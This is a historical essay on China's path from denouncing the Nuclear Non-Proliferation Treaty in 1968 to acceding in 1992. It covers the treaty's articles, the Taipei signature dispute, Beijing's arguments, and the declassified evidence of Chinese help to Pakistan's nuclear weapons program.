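# China and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: From Denunciation in 1968 to Accession in 1992

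## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty require, and what place did it give China?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Most of its members renounce nuclear weapons, but five may keep theirs in return for a different set of duties. These five are the United States, Russia (in 1968 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China.

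China did not take its place among the five until 1992. In 1968 it denounced the treaty as a plot by the two superpowers. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang pledged that China would not help other countries develop nuclear weapons, a large part of what a nuclear power promises under the treaty, but China still did not join. It joined on 9 March 1992, when it deposited its papers in London, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992). Chinese diplomats have since come to call the treaty the "cornerstone" of the whole system against proliferation, the word used in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011).

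This history is odd for a state that the treaty favours, and explanations of it differ. Chinese officials may have come to share the norm that nuclear weapons should not spread. They may have cared about China's reputation, or wanted to escape the isolation that followed the killings in Beijing in June 1989. Or membership may simply have come to serve China's interests. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what membership involved.

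### The articles

The treaty has eleven articles and fills only a few pages in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the copy of the text from UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Five of the articles set out the bargain, and a sixth contains a definition.

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons, or control of them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including allies and other nuclear powers. It also bars them from helping, encouraging or inducing any non-nuclear-weapon state to build or obtain such weapons. This second ban applies to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty as well as those inside it, so it covers Pakistan, which never signed. Joining the treaty would therefore have given China a legal duty to the other members not to assist a Pakistani bomb, a duty it did not have under the NPT while it remained outside.

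Article II is the matching promise from the other side. Non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive nuclear weapons, not to make them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The same goes for any "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot escape by calling its bomb a tool for digging canals. (Under Article V the nuclear powers were to share the benefits of peaceful explosions, an idea that governments still took seriously in 1968.)

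Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957. The state keeps records of its nuclear material and reports the figures. Inspectors compare the records with what they find in the plants, and use seals, cameras and other instruments at the points where material could go missing. They cannot stop a government from diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons, but the risk of detection is meant to deter it from trying.

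The first paragraph of Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent duty, but they may accept safeguards voluntarily. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force from September 1989, two and a half years before China joined the NPT. The second paragraph is the only part of Article III that constrains a nuclear-weapon state with reactors or fuel to sell. It bars every member from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with uranium, plutonium or equipment specially designed for processing or producing weapons-usable material, even for peaceful purposes, unless safeguards cover the material.

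The safeguards article, Article III, was also among the hardest to negotiate. Declassified American papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) document the dispute. Members of Euratom, the Western European nuclear authority, thought their own inspections were sufficient and did not want the IAEA in their plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Euratom because all its members belonged to NATO. When Washington and Moscow put forward an agreed draft in August 1967, they had to leave Article III blank. Moscow gave way in January 1968, accepting a formula that let states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group.

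Article IV is part of what the non-nuclear states got in return. It affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This is in some tension with the rest of the treaty, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department analyst warned before the treaty opened for signature that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw, and then build weapons quickly. Article X allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

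The other concession to the non-nuclear states was Article VI, on disarmament. It commits members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. The article requires only negotiation and sets no deadline or number of warheads, so a nuclear power can claim to be complying for a long time without disarming. The August 1967 draft had no such article, only general language in the preamble. Mexico was the first government to propose one, and other non-aligned states pressed for it.

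| Article | What a nuclear-weapon state owes | What a non-nuclear-weapon state owes |
|---|---|---|
| I and II: weapons | No transfer of weapons to anyone; no help to non-nuclear-weapon states in getting them | No making, acquiring or receiving of weapons; no seeking of help to make them |
| III.1: safeguards at home | Nothing | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| III.2: exports to non-nuclear-weapon states | Safeguards on nuclear material and on material that special equipment handles or produces | The same |
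| IV: peaceful uses | To facilitate exchange, with a right to take part in it | The same |
| VI: disarmament | To negotiate in good faith | The same |

The first two of the five rows are unequal because non-nuclear-weapon states must give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, while nuclear-weapon states don't have to do either. The other three rows are formally equal.

### Two kinds of proliferation

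Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them, from vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Nonproliferation* gives both senses of the word. Much of the dispute about the NPT depends on this distinction.

The treaty uses specific prohibitions and inspections to prevent horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Its only provision against vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals, is Article VI, which requires parties to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. A government that thought the superpowers' arsenals were the main danger could fairly call this lopsided, and Beijing was one of several that did. India complained of a two-tier system, Italian officials spoke of "second-class status", and Brazil's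 government saw an affront to its sovereignty. China's complaint was stranger because it would have joined as a nuclear-weapon state, while the other three would have joined as non-nuclear-weapon states.

The vocabulary of proliferation has since been used to criticize China too. Project Syndicate's 2024 commentary *The Other Proliferation* uses "vertical proliferation" to mean the arms build-up of the existing nuclear powers, and cites China as its leading example, ahead of Russia and the United States.

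### The cut-off date

Paragraph 3 of Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty does not name the states that qualify, but five had met the definition by the cut-off date.

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, more than two years before the treaty's cutoff, so it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. It did not have to apply for this status and could not lose it by declining to join. The duties in Article I apply only to nuclear-weapon states that are parties, so China had no obligations under the treaty while it stayed outside.

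No other state can later become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India exploded a device in May 1974, which it called peaceful, but the treaty still classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the definition would require an amendment. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state that is a party and every other party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment alone once it has joined.

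The treaty thus offered China a privileged position, whatever its value to Beijing. China could have joined in 1968 without dismantling any warheads or admitting inspectors, and it would have gained a veto over amendments.

### A treaty made without Beijing

China did not help to draft the treaty and had no opportunity to influence its terms. The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons went back to an Irish resolution at the United Nations in 1959. The drafting took place mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired and to which China did not belong. The two chairmen settled texts in private and then brought them to the committee. Their allies and the leading non-aligned states won changes, including to Articles III and VI. West Germany won so many that President Lyndon Johnson joked that the Germans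 had practically written the treaty.

China's bomb was one of the reasons for negotiating the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, China's test of October 1964 raised fears around the world that India, Japan and others would follow. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, told the Canadians in 1967 that with "China at her back" she had to keep her own nuclear option open. In January 1968, American officials tried to work out why Moscow now wanted the treaty so much. They thought it had at first cared mostly about keeping the bomb from West Germany, and suspected that the Chinese tests had helped to widen its concern. Although the negotiators treated China's arsenal as part of the problem, they defined nuclear-weapon states in a way that allowed China to keep it.

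China was not the only nuclear power outside the treaty. France also had the bomb and qualified under the cut-off date, but did not join. French officials publicly called the treaty a sham, saying it could neither halt the spread of weapons nor bring about disarmament. But France promised to behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty", as quoted in the online chronology *In the World*. China made no such promise in 1968. France acceded on 3 August 1992, five months after China, and the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) put the membership by then at more than 150 states. Any explanation of China's accession that looks only at China needs to allow for the fact that the two nuclear powers that had held out longest joined so close together.

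### Who was "China" in 1968?

There is a further complication, which is that China did sign the treaty in 1968. At least, a government calling itself China did.

After the Communists won the civil war in 1949, the government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan but continued to claim to represent the whole country. The United States recognized that claim until the end of 1978. The government in Taiwan also held China's seat at the United Nations when the General Assembly voted to commend the NPT on 12 June 1968, and it cast one of the 95 votes in favour.

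Taipei's representative signed the treaty in Washington on 1 July 1968, the first day it was open for signature, and Taipei deposited its ratification there on 27 January 1970, according to the American status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003). A list in the Australian government's files, *Signatories to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1971), includes "China, Republic of" among the 97 governments that signed before the treaty entered into force, and gives the same signing date. Beijing cited both dates in the statement accompanying its 1992 accession, which declared Taipei's signature and ratification "illegal and null and void".

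Taipei had no nuclear weapons, and its signature did not restrain Beijing, which had them. The signature could still annoy Beijing, because a rival government had accepted, in China's name, a treaty that Beijing was denouncing.

In October 1971 the General Assembly gave China's UN seat to Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, holds that Taiwan then ceased to be a party to the NPT, but the United States government regards the authorities on Taiwan as still bound by the treaty, and those authorities say they will continue to observe it. In 1972 Beijing told the United Nations that every multilateral treaty Taipei had signed or ratified for China since 1 October 1949 was void, and that it would study each one before deciding whether to join. On that view, China had inherited no obligations under the NPT.

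By then China could no longer sign the treaty, because signature had closed when the treaty entered into force. It could only accede, or join without having signed, which has the same legal effect. Under Article IX, a state that joins late is bound from the day it deposits its instrument of accession with one of the three depositary governments, in London, Moscow or Washington. China deposited in London on 9 March 1992 and in Washington on 17 March, which is why some lists give the later date.

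The dispute over who represented China did not prevent Beijing from joining the treaty. The treaty was open to "all States", with no requirement of UN membership, and governments could sign in London, Moscow or Washington, depending on where they were recognized. East Germany, which Washington did not recognize, signed in Moscow on the first day. Britain and the Soviet Union already recognized Beijing in 1968, so Chinese diplomats could have signed in London or Moscow while Taipei signed in Washington. Beijing no doubt had a real grievance over its exclusion from the UN and the Geneva talks, but it stayed outside the treaty for another twenty years after gaining the UN seat in 1971.

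## Why did China denounce the treaty?

Most of Beijing's case against the 1968 NPT had already appeared in its 1963 attack on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. American, British and Soviet negotiators concluded that agreement in Moscow on 25 July 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The three powers had been testing for years, while China did not conduct its first test until fifteen months later, and that test was above ground, which the treaty prohibited.

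### The test ban of 1963

The Chinese government answered on 31 July with a statement denouncing the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", which Taiwan Today, a publication of the rival government in Taipei, quoted with disapproval. The statement also proposed an alternative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. All countries were to renounce nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. As first steps, they would close foreign bases, stop all tests, and create several nuclear-free zones, including one in Latin America and one in Asia and the Pacific that covered the United States and the Soviet Union. They would also neither import nor export nuclear weapons or the data needed to make them. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the plan to all heads of government in a letter printed in Peking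 Review (1963), the official English-language weekly.

The ban on exports resembles what Article I of the NPT later required of nuclear powers. Two weeks after proposing it, though, Beijing published an argument for spreading the bomb. In a government statement in the weekly's 16 August issue, it said that whether nuclear weapons help peace "depends on who possesses them". It argued that they endangered peace in imperialist hands but protected it in socialist hands, so the more socialist countries had them the better, as long as the imperialists refused a general ban. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a dissertation on American and Chinese diplomacy, quotes this passage and a broader remark by Zhou from 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had the bomb. Chinese officials also claimed that any sovereign state had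 a legal right to build one. They did not always notice that this right, unlike one limited to socialist states, would extend to West Germany and Japan.

The August statement was part of a quarrel with Moscow. In July the Soviet Communist Party had declared that the atomic bomb "does not adhere to the class principle", a line that, according to Clemens (1965) in *Moscow and Arms Control*, summed up the difference between the two parties. Beijing also had a more concrete grievance, because the Soviet Union had agreed in October 1957 to help China towards nuclear weapons but stopped in June 1959. In its letter of 20 June 1959, translated by the Wilson Center (1959), a research institute in Washington, Moscow linked the refusal to test-ban talks in Geneva, saying that the Chinese had asked for a sample bomb and design data just as an agreement with the West seemed possible. The charge of collusion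 therefore had some basis, since Soviet leaders had put a deal with Washington ahead of a bomb for China.

Peking Radio alleged that the test ban was meant "to bind China hand and foot", and a State Department spokesman replied that it was "not collusion against anyone", NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. He said the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons but had no specific agreement with Moscow about it. According to an American analysis from the same period, in the National Security Archive, the Soviets were now arguing publicly against a Chinese bomb for the first time. Both governments evidently opposed a Chinese bomb, whether or not they had an agreement.

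Zhou gave a fuller version of the argument to a delegation of Kenyan politicians on 5 September. He told them that the three powers had given up atmospheric tests because they already had the data they needed. They could still test underground, make, stockpile and use weapons, and pass them to allies. He said that peace-loving countries that signed would lose the right to the bomb and remain open to nuclear blackmail, and he called the treaty "a huge swindle" (Zhou, 1963, *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)*). His private remarks closely match the public line, but he was trying to win over his guests, so the match is weak evidence that he believed all of it.

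In its defence, the Soviet government conceded part of China's case. It replied, in a statement preserved in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past, that the treaty had not restricted American underground tests or stockpiles, but had not restricted Soviet ones either.

### The article of June 1968

On 13 June 1968, the day after the UN General Assembly voted to commend the NPT, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed a denunciation under the byline "Commentator". The official English version, in Peking Review (1968), is titled "A Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union". Beijing had also used the word "fraud" for the test ban. Medeiros gives the title as "A Nuclear Collusion Plotted by the United States and the Soviet Union", and both "collusion" and "plot" appear in the text.

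The denunciation was written during the Cultural Revolution, and its language reflects that. It called the treaty a crime of the "Soviet revisionist renegade clique" and said the two nuclear overlords were sinking like the sun behind the western hills. But it also made several distinct objections, some of them good, which Chinese officials went on repeating in calmer language for years.

### How well do the arguments hold up?

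Commentator's main complaint was that other countries would have to accept an American and Soviet nuclear monopoly for ever. There was no such monopoly in 1968, and Commentator conceded that it "was broken long ago". Commentator also called the NPT a "thoroughly unequal treaty", a phrase Chinese readers knew from the agreements foreign powers had forced on the Qing dynasty.

China's argument that the treaty protected a nuclear monopoly had been much stronger against the 1963 test ban. China had no bomb then, and a promise not to test in the atmosphere would have made it harder to get one. The Chinese government's *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), a reprint of its statement on the day of its first nuclear test, described the test ban as an attempt to consolidate the monopoly of three nuclear powers. Four years later, China made the same accusation against two powers over the Non-Proliferation Treaty,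 even though that treaty recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state.

A better objection was that the NPT restricted weak countries but not strong ones. Commentator quoted a proverb in which magistrates may burn down houses while common people may not even light lamps. The objection was fair on weapons but less so on nuclear energy, which the treaty allowed every country to pursue.

Commentator also attacked an offer of "nuclear protection" for states that joined, saying it would turn them into "protectorates". The offer was probably the draft Security Council resolution that the three powers submitted with the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 June 1968* (1968). Commentator warned that a nuclear umbrella over India and other neighbours would help to encircle China. India then refused to join the treaty.

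In 1963 Peking Radio complained that the powers wanted to bind China hand and foot. Commentator later used the same image for what the NPT did to non-nuclear states. Beijing's use of this argument about the weak was odd, because China itself had become a nuclear state in October 1964.

Chinese officials later argued that vertical proliferation causes horizontal proliferation. In their view, the superpowers' growing arsenals threatened other states and made them want a deterrent, so the bomb would keep spreading until the superpowers disarmed. Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, was still arguing in 1985 that it was one-sided to look only at horizontal proliferation. Medeiros points out that the theory conveniently implied that stopping the spread was mainly the superpowers' job and hardly China's.

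China's own history is the best evidence for the claim that the superpowers' arsenals caused proliferation. Medeiros cites the writer John Gittings, who counted seven American nuclear threats against China in the 1950s. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American institution, Mao Zedong authorized the bomb project in January 1955 largely in response to such threats, saying that a nation needed the weapon if it did not want to be intimidated. India fits the claim less well. The threat Indira Gandhi named was China, a new nuclear state, so if arsenals cause proliferation, China's small arsenal did so too.

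Commentator complained that the nuclear powers had not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and the treaty indeed contained no promise about their use. Chinese officials usually asked for a broader pledge of no first use, which means never using nuclear weapons first against anyone. China had made that pledge itself on the day of its first nuclear test and invited the other nuclear powers to match it.

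A weak nuclear power gives up little by pledging no first use. With a handful of bombs, China had every reason not to start a nuclear war with either superpower, and an American pledge would have mattered more to China than China's did to Washington. Still, Beijing held to this position steadily, and a 1975 study for the Brookings Institution, which Medeiros quotes, suggested that the pledge might work as an anti-proliferation policy by making other states less afraid of China. But Beijing would not concede much to get an American pledge. In June 1966, according to NZPA's *Limited Test Ban*, *People's Daily* revealed that the American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use agreement in connection with the test ban. The newspaper publicly answered this exploratory question by saying that China would not join the test ban under any circumstances or attend any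 disarmament conference.

The last objection was that China had no hand in writing the treaty. The clearest account of it comes from Sha Zukang, the diplomat who in practice led China's delegation to the 1995 NPT conference. "Why should we join?" he asked in a 2016 interview in Beijing (Heilmann 2016, *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*). Other governments had negotiated, signed and ratified the treaty before Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations, and those governments had kept China under sanctions and refused it diplomatic relations. In Sha's telling, the West saw China as a communist dictatorship, while the Chinese saw Westerners as imperialists who had invaded and bullied their country.

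Sha connected this with fear. He maintained that China was the only country that had lived for decades under real nuclear threat, and that the threat had come from both superpowers. He cited the Korean War, the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and a Soviet threat in 1973. He said China built its weapons "not because we love it" but to stop others from using theirs.

The part about the United States is sound. Gittings's list covers the same crises, and American planning continued after them. The Nautilus Institute, which has published declassified American command histories, lists a 1963 plan for full-scale war against Soviet and Chinese forces and a plan for defending South Korea that included nuclear strikes. "The only country" is an exaggeration, since the Soviet Union faced American nuclear weapons too. Historians commonly date the Soviet threat to China to the border fighting of 1969, and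 even that is too late to explain the denunciation of 1968. Sha was twenty in 1968 and had no part in the decision. He was speaking from memory and put China's accession in 1993, a year late. His account is better evidence of how Chinese diplomats came to understand the refusal than of why their leaders made it.

China's exclusion from drafting the treaty cannot have been a sufficient reason for denouncing it. Two years before the treaty, Beijing had announced that it would attend no disarmament conference. It wanted the world summit that Zhou Enlai had proposed in 1963, but on its own agenda. In the early 1970s, it accepted another agreement that it had not helped to write.

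### What China did

That agreement was the treaty making Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which the states of the region had negotiated by 1967. In a protocol to the treaty, the nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. China signed the protocol even though the members were giving up the bomb, which Beijing had said every sovereign state had a right to possess. Unlike the NPT, the treaty came with a promise about use, and the states giving up the bomb had asked for it themselves. Beijing had also included a Latin American zone in its own list of proposals in July 1963.

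Chinese leaders were also more careful with the bomb than their 1963 statements implied. When asked about nuclear cooperation in 1965, Foreign Minister Chen Yi said China was ready to help with reactors and the peaceful use of atomic energy. But he called a request for help in making atom bombs "not realistic", according to the official English text on the Marxists Internet Archive. Medeiros takes this as the first such acknowledgement by a Chinese leader. Chen may have meant that China disapproved, or only that it lacked the resources to help a year after its first test.

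The refusals reported in the years that followed suggest that more than a lack of means kept China from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. According to Medeiros, China turned down a request for help with nuclear weapons from President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt in the late 1960s, and a similar one from Libya in 1970. The evidence is second-hand, since his sources are a book by Mohamed Heikal, the Egyptian editor who was close to Nasser, a later study of nuclear rivalry in the Middle East, and a newspaper report. If the reports are right, Beijing defended the right of developing countries to have the bomb but declined to help two of them get it. It did not show the same restraint with Pakistan later.

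Medeiros sees fear of a Japanese bomb as a central motive for this moderation. Zhou told foreign visitors in the early 1970s that Japan's economic and military growth could lead to nuclear weapons, perhaps with American help. Chen had cited the possibility of a nuclear-armed Japan as early as May 1958, as one of his reasons for supporting disarmament and a halt to tests. Given this fear, the NPT was useful to China, whatever Beijing published about it, because it offered a way to hold Japan to non-nuclear status. China did not have to join to get that benefit, since Japan's signature would bind Japan either way.

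### Principle, propaganda or interest?

A letter the Chinese Communist Party sent to Moscow in June 1963 is good evidence that its disarmament proposals were partly for show. The party wrote that communists should propose general disarmament in order "to expose and combat the imperialists' arms expansion and war preparations". It accepted that pressure might force the imperialists into some agreement, but treated general disarmament as a false road to peace. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha, 1964), a confidential paper for India's foreign ministry, quoted the letter and concluded that Beijing was using extreme proposals to justify its own bomb. Sinha was hardly neutral, writing little more than a year after China had defeated India in a border war, but the letter supports this conclusion.

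Chinese leaders also did not object to nuclear tests as such. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Chen hailed the decision as a step in defence of world peace, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Talks on Bomb*. Two years later, after the alliance had broken down, Beijing attacked the Soviet government for agreeing to stop some of its tests.

In October 1963 Chen told Japanese journalists that "even if China has to go without trousers, it must have modern weapons," according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China*. In the version printed in TIME's *Red China Who Needs Pants*, he said that China would end up a second- or third-class nation without the bomb. His emphasis on security and rank fits Medeiros's view that through the early 1960s Beijing opposed non-proliferation mainly because it wanted to build its own weapons without constraint, and that ideology was secondary. China's softer tone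 after its first nuclear test also fits this view.

China's wish to build its own nuclear arsenal does not fully explain why it denounced the NPT in 1968, because it could have signed the treaty and kept building. Its main obligation under the treaty would have been not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and according to Chen, China was not doing so.

Signing would have damaged China's standing. In May 1965 Zhou told a meeting of senior officials that the bomb had won China new admiration among the non-aligned countries, according to the archive's summary of *Politburo Talk by Zhou Enlai* (1965). In private remarks from the same year, published by the Wilson Center, a Chinese speaker described an Afro-Asian meeting where delegates publicly regretted the Chinese tests but privately congratulated China. Leaders who believed this had reason to think that their influence in Asia and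 Africa came from defying the superpowers. Endorsing a superpower treaty that many non-nuclear states resented would have put that influence at risk. It would also have meant siding with Moscow during the Cultural Revolution, when "revisionist" was among the worst accusations one Chinese official could make against another.

Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, describes the refusal as opposition to hegemony and solidarity with the Third World. This captures China's political stance but makes refusing sound like a greater sacrifice than it was. China already had nuclear weapons, the treaty was going ahead without it, and the states Beijing most wanted to keep from getting the bomb were being pressed to join. Principle is most credible as an explanation for China's position on the use of nuclear weapons, where it made the same promise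 it asked of others. It is least credible as an explanation for China's claim that all nations had a right to the bomb, because Beijing reportedly turned down countries that asked for its help in getting one.

China kept using the same slogans against the treaty after the circumstances that had produced them changed. On 30 May 1978, *People's Daily* was still calling the NPT a conspiracy to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the two superpowers. Seven months later, the United States recognized the government in Beijing.

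## What help did China give Pakistan's weapons program?

While *People's Daily* was still repeating its slogans of 1968, China was very probably helping Pakistan towards a bomb. The evidence is uneven. Some comes from American intelligence papers of the time, which the US government has since declassified with long passages blacked out. Officials leaked more to newspapers. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister who started the weapons program, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran its uranium enrichment, also left accounts. The rest, including nearly everything about motives, is inference. Chinese officials have never admitted to helping.

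### From assurances to an agreement

China fought a war with India in 1962, and Pakistan did so in 1965. When the United States stopped selling weapons to both countries over the 1965 war, China became Pakistan's main supplier, according to the National Security Archive's guide to declassified American papers (2004). State Department analysts wrote in 1968 that China was giving Pakistan interest-free loans, and that Pakistani officers had apparently given the Chinese access to an American F-104 fighter, in breach of the terms on which the United States had supplied it. But in the 1960s the department's analysts also thought China was short of resources and "cautious and indecisive" about giving nuclear help to anyone, according to the Wilson Center, which fits China's refusals to Egypt and Libya.

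The State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* described Pakistan as "badly shaken" by India's nuclear test of May 1974 and looking for security assurances from the major powers. In late June, *The Times* of London reported that China had made Pakistan a pledge over the nuclear threat.

China had pledged to support Pakistan against a nuclear threat, and American intelligence came to believe that Beijing had also privately offered to help Pakistan build a bomb. A joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, dated January 1983, lists Chinese "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability. William Burr, who directs the National Security Archive's nuclear documentation project, released the estimate with other papers in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (2013). The analysts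 were writing nine years after the event, and censors have removed large parts of the text, so the estimate is better evidence of what Washington believed than of what Beijing said.

Bhutto wrote a testament in prison after the army overthrew him in July 1977 and before General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq's government hanged him in April 1979. In it, he described an agreement he had concluded in June 1976, after eleven years of negotiation, as perhaps his greatest contribution to Pakistan's survival. He did not name the other party or say what the agreement covered. Historians usually infer that it was a nuclear bargain with China. They may well be right, but their evidence is the account of a man who had been condemned to death and had a reputation to defend.

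Khan's account supports this. R. Jeffrey Smith and Joby Warrick reported in the *Washington Post* in November 2009 that he described a 1976 meeting between Bhutto and the dying Mao Zedong that "set the terms of the exchange". The National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, summarizes their article in *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). Mao received Bhutto in late May, close to the June date Bhutto gave. The 1983 intelligence estimate also dates a Chinese commitment to provide nuclear weapons technology to 1976, but calls it "hedged and conditional", which doesn't sound much like the finished bargain Khan described.

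It is unclear who in Beijing could have decided to help Pakistan in mid-1976. Zhou Enlai had died in January, Deng Xiaoping had lost his posts in April for the second time, Mao was dying, and Hua Guofeng had only recently become premier. Perhaps Mao decided alone. The National Security Archive suggests instead that people in the Chinese military, which had strong influence in the nuclear establishment, may have eventually chosen to help. The help apparently continued into the early 1980s, when Deng was firmly in charge, so the confusion of 1976 can't fully explain it.

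U.S. officials noticed nothing at the time. When Bhutto described his talk with Mao to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in August 1976, he left out anything sensitive. Kissinger was worried about Pakistan's plans to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Uranium enrichment was not yet a concern, according to Unredacted.

### The bomb design

American officials first recorded Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan in July 1977, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote that China was starting to offer fuel services and technical assistance for the power reactor at Karachi. The National Security Archive lists this as aid to projects related to nuclear weapons, because the reactor's fuel would later be a source of plutonium. That overstates the link to weapons, since the assistance was for running a power station.

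In September 1979 Charles Van Doren, a senior American arms control official, told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was doing anything to help Pakistan's weapons program. By December intelligence analysts were less sure. They had no hard evidence and called the "precise nature and extent" of the cooperation uncertain, according to the catalogue entry for the CIA's *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (1979).

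The evidence of Chinese help became much stronger in 1982. An intelligence note of 4 June referred to new evidence, apparently from the British, of a "significant" Chinese role, at least in weapon design. In October, President Ronald Reagan's envoy General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, met Zia in Islamabad and showed him drawings of Chinese-influenced designs that American intelligence had obtained. Zia replied that Pakistan had "nothing" in the nuclear weapons field and suggested that its enemies had made up the information. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes both episodes. Three months after the meeting, the joint estimate raised the possibility that China had handed over a "fairly comprehensive package" of proven design information.

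Later summaries tend to drop the word "possibility." The Wilson Center, for example, writes that the CIA acquired information in the late 1970s "suggesting and later confirming" that China had supplied weapon designs. The 1983 analysts did not claim to have confirmed this, at least in the passages the CIA has released.

When Libya abandoned its nuclear program, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the weapon design documents that Pakistan had supplied to the Libyans. The National Security Archive considered this the first physical evidence to link China conclusively with Pakistan's weapons program. The find does not establish when the papers reached Pakistan or who in China approved the transfer. Even after the discovery, the Archive called the extent of official Chinese help "conjectural".

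### The uranium

Khan is the main source on the uranium transfer. By his account, he travelled with the Pakistani delegation to Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed senior Chinese nuclear officials on the enrichment technology he had stolen from a Dutch company. Pakistanis then helped China to build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong, in central China. In return China gave Pakistan the design of a weapon, 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The *Post* described the 50 kilograms as enough for two bombs.

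*China as Nuclear Proliferator*, from the Indian think tank C3S, quotes a letter in which Khan gave further quantities: 10 tons of natural uranium hexafluoride and 5 tons enriched to 3 per cent. C3S quotes the letter second-hand, from a newspaper. The main claims agree with the *Post*'s report, but this is weak corroboration because both reports rely on Khan.

Khan was in a position to know, but he also had a motive to exaggerate. By the time these accounts appeared, he was known for nuclear sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a story in which Mao and Bhutto set the terms made his dealings look like state policy. The Libyan find and the American papers of 1982 and 1983 support his claim about the design. There is also some support for his claim to have shared centrifuges, the machines that Pakistan used to enrich uranium. Burr thinks that a heavily censored passage on Chinese "involvement"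 in Pakistan's enrichment program probably refers to technology that Pakistan gave to China. Khan's figure of 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is plausible, but it has no comparable support in the declassified papers.

### The assessment of June 1983

The most often quoted State Department paper is a short briefing on Pakistan's nuclear program. Battle, in *India and Pakistan*, dates it 23 June 1983, while the National Security Archive's later collection has 22 June. The department wrote that there was "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons. It was more guarded about China's part, writing that it now believed the two countries had cooperated in producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, and "possibly also" in weapon design.

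The State Department was more confident about China's help with fissile material than about its help with the design, yet the evidence for the design has held up better. One explanation is that American analysts knew the two countries were working together on enrichment but misjudged which was teaching the other. According to Unredacted, the paper reports that Pakistan had "sought help" from China with enrichment, whereas Khan and Burr both say the technology went mainly from Pakistan to China. The paper concerns cooperation in making fissile material, and its published summaries don't mention a gift of finished uranium, so it can't be used to confirm Khan's claim of 50 kilograms.

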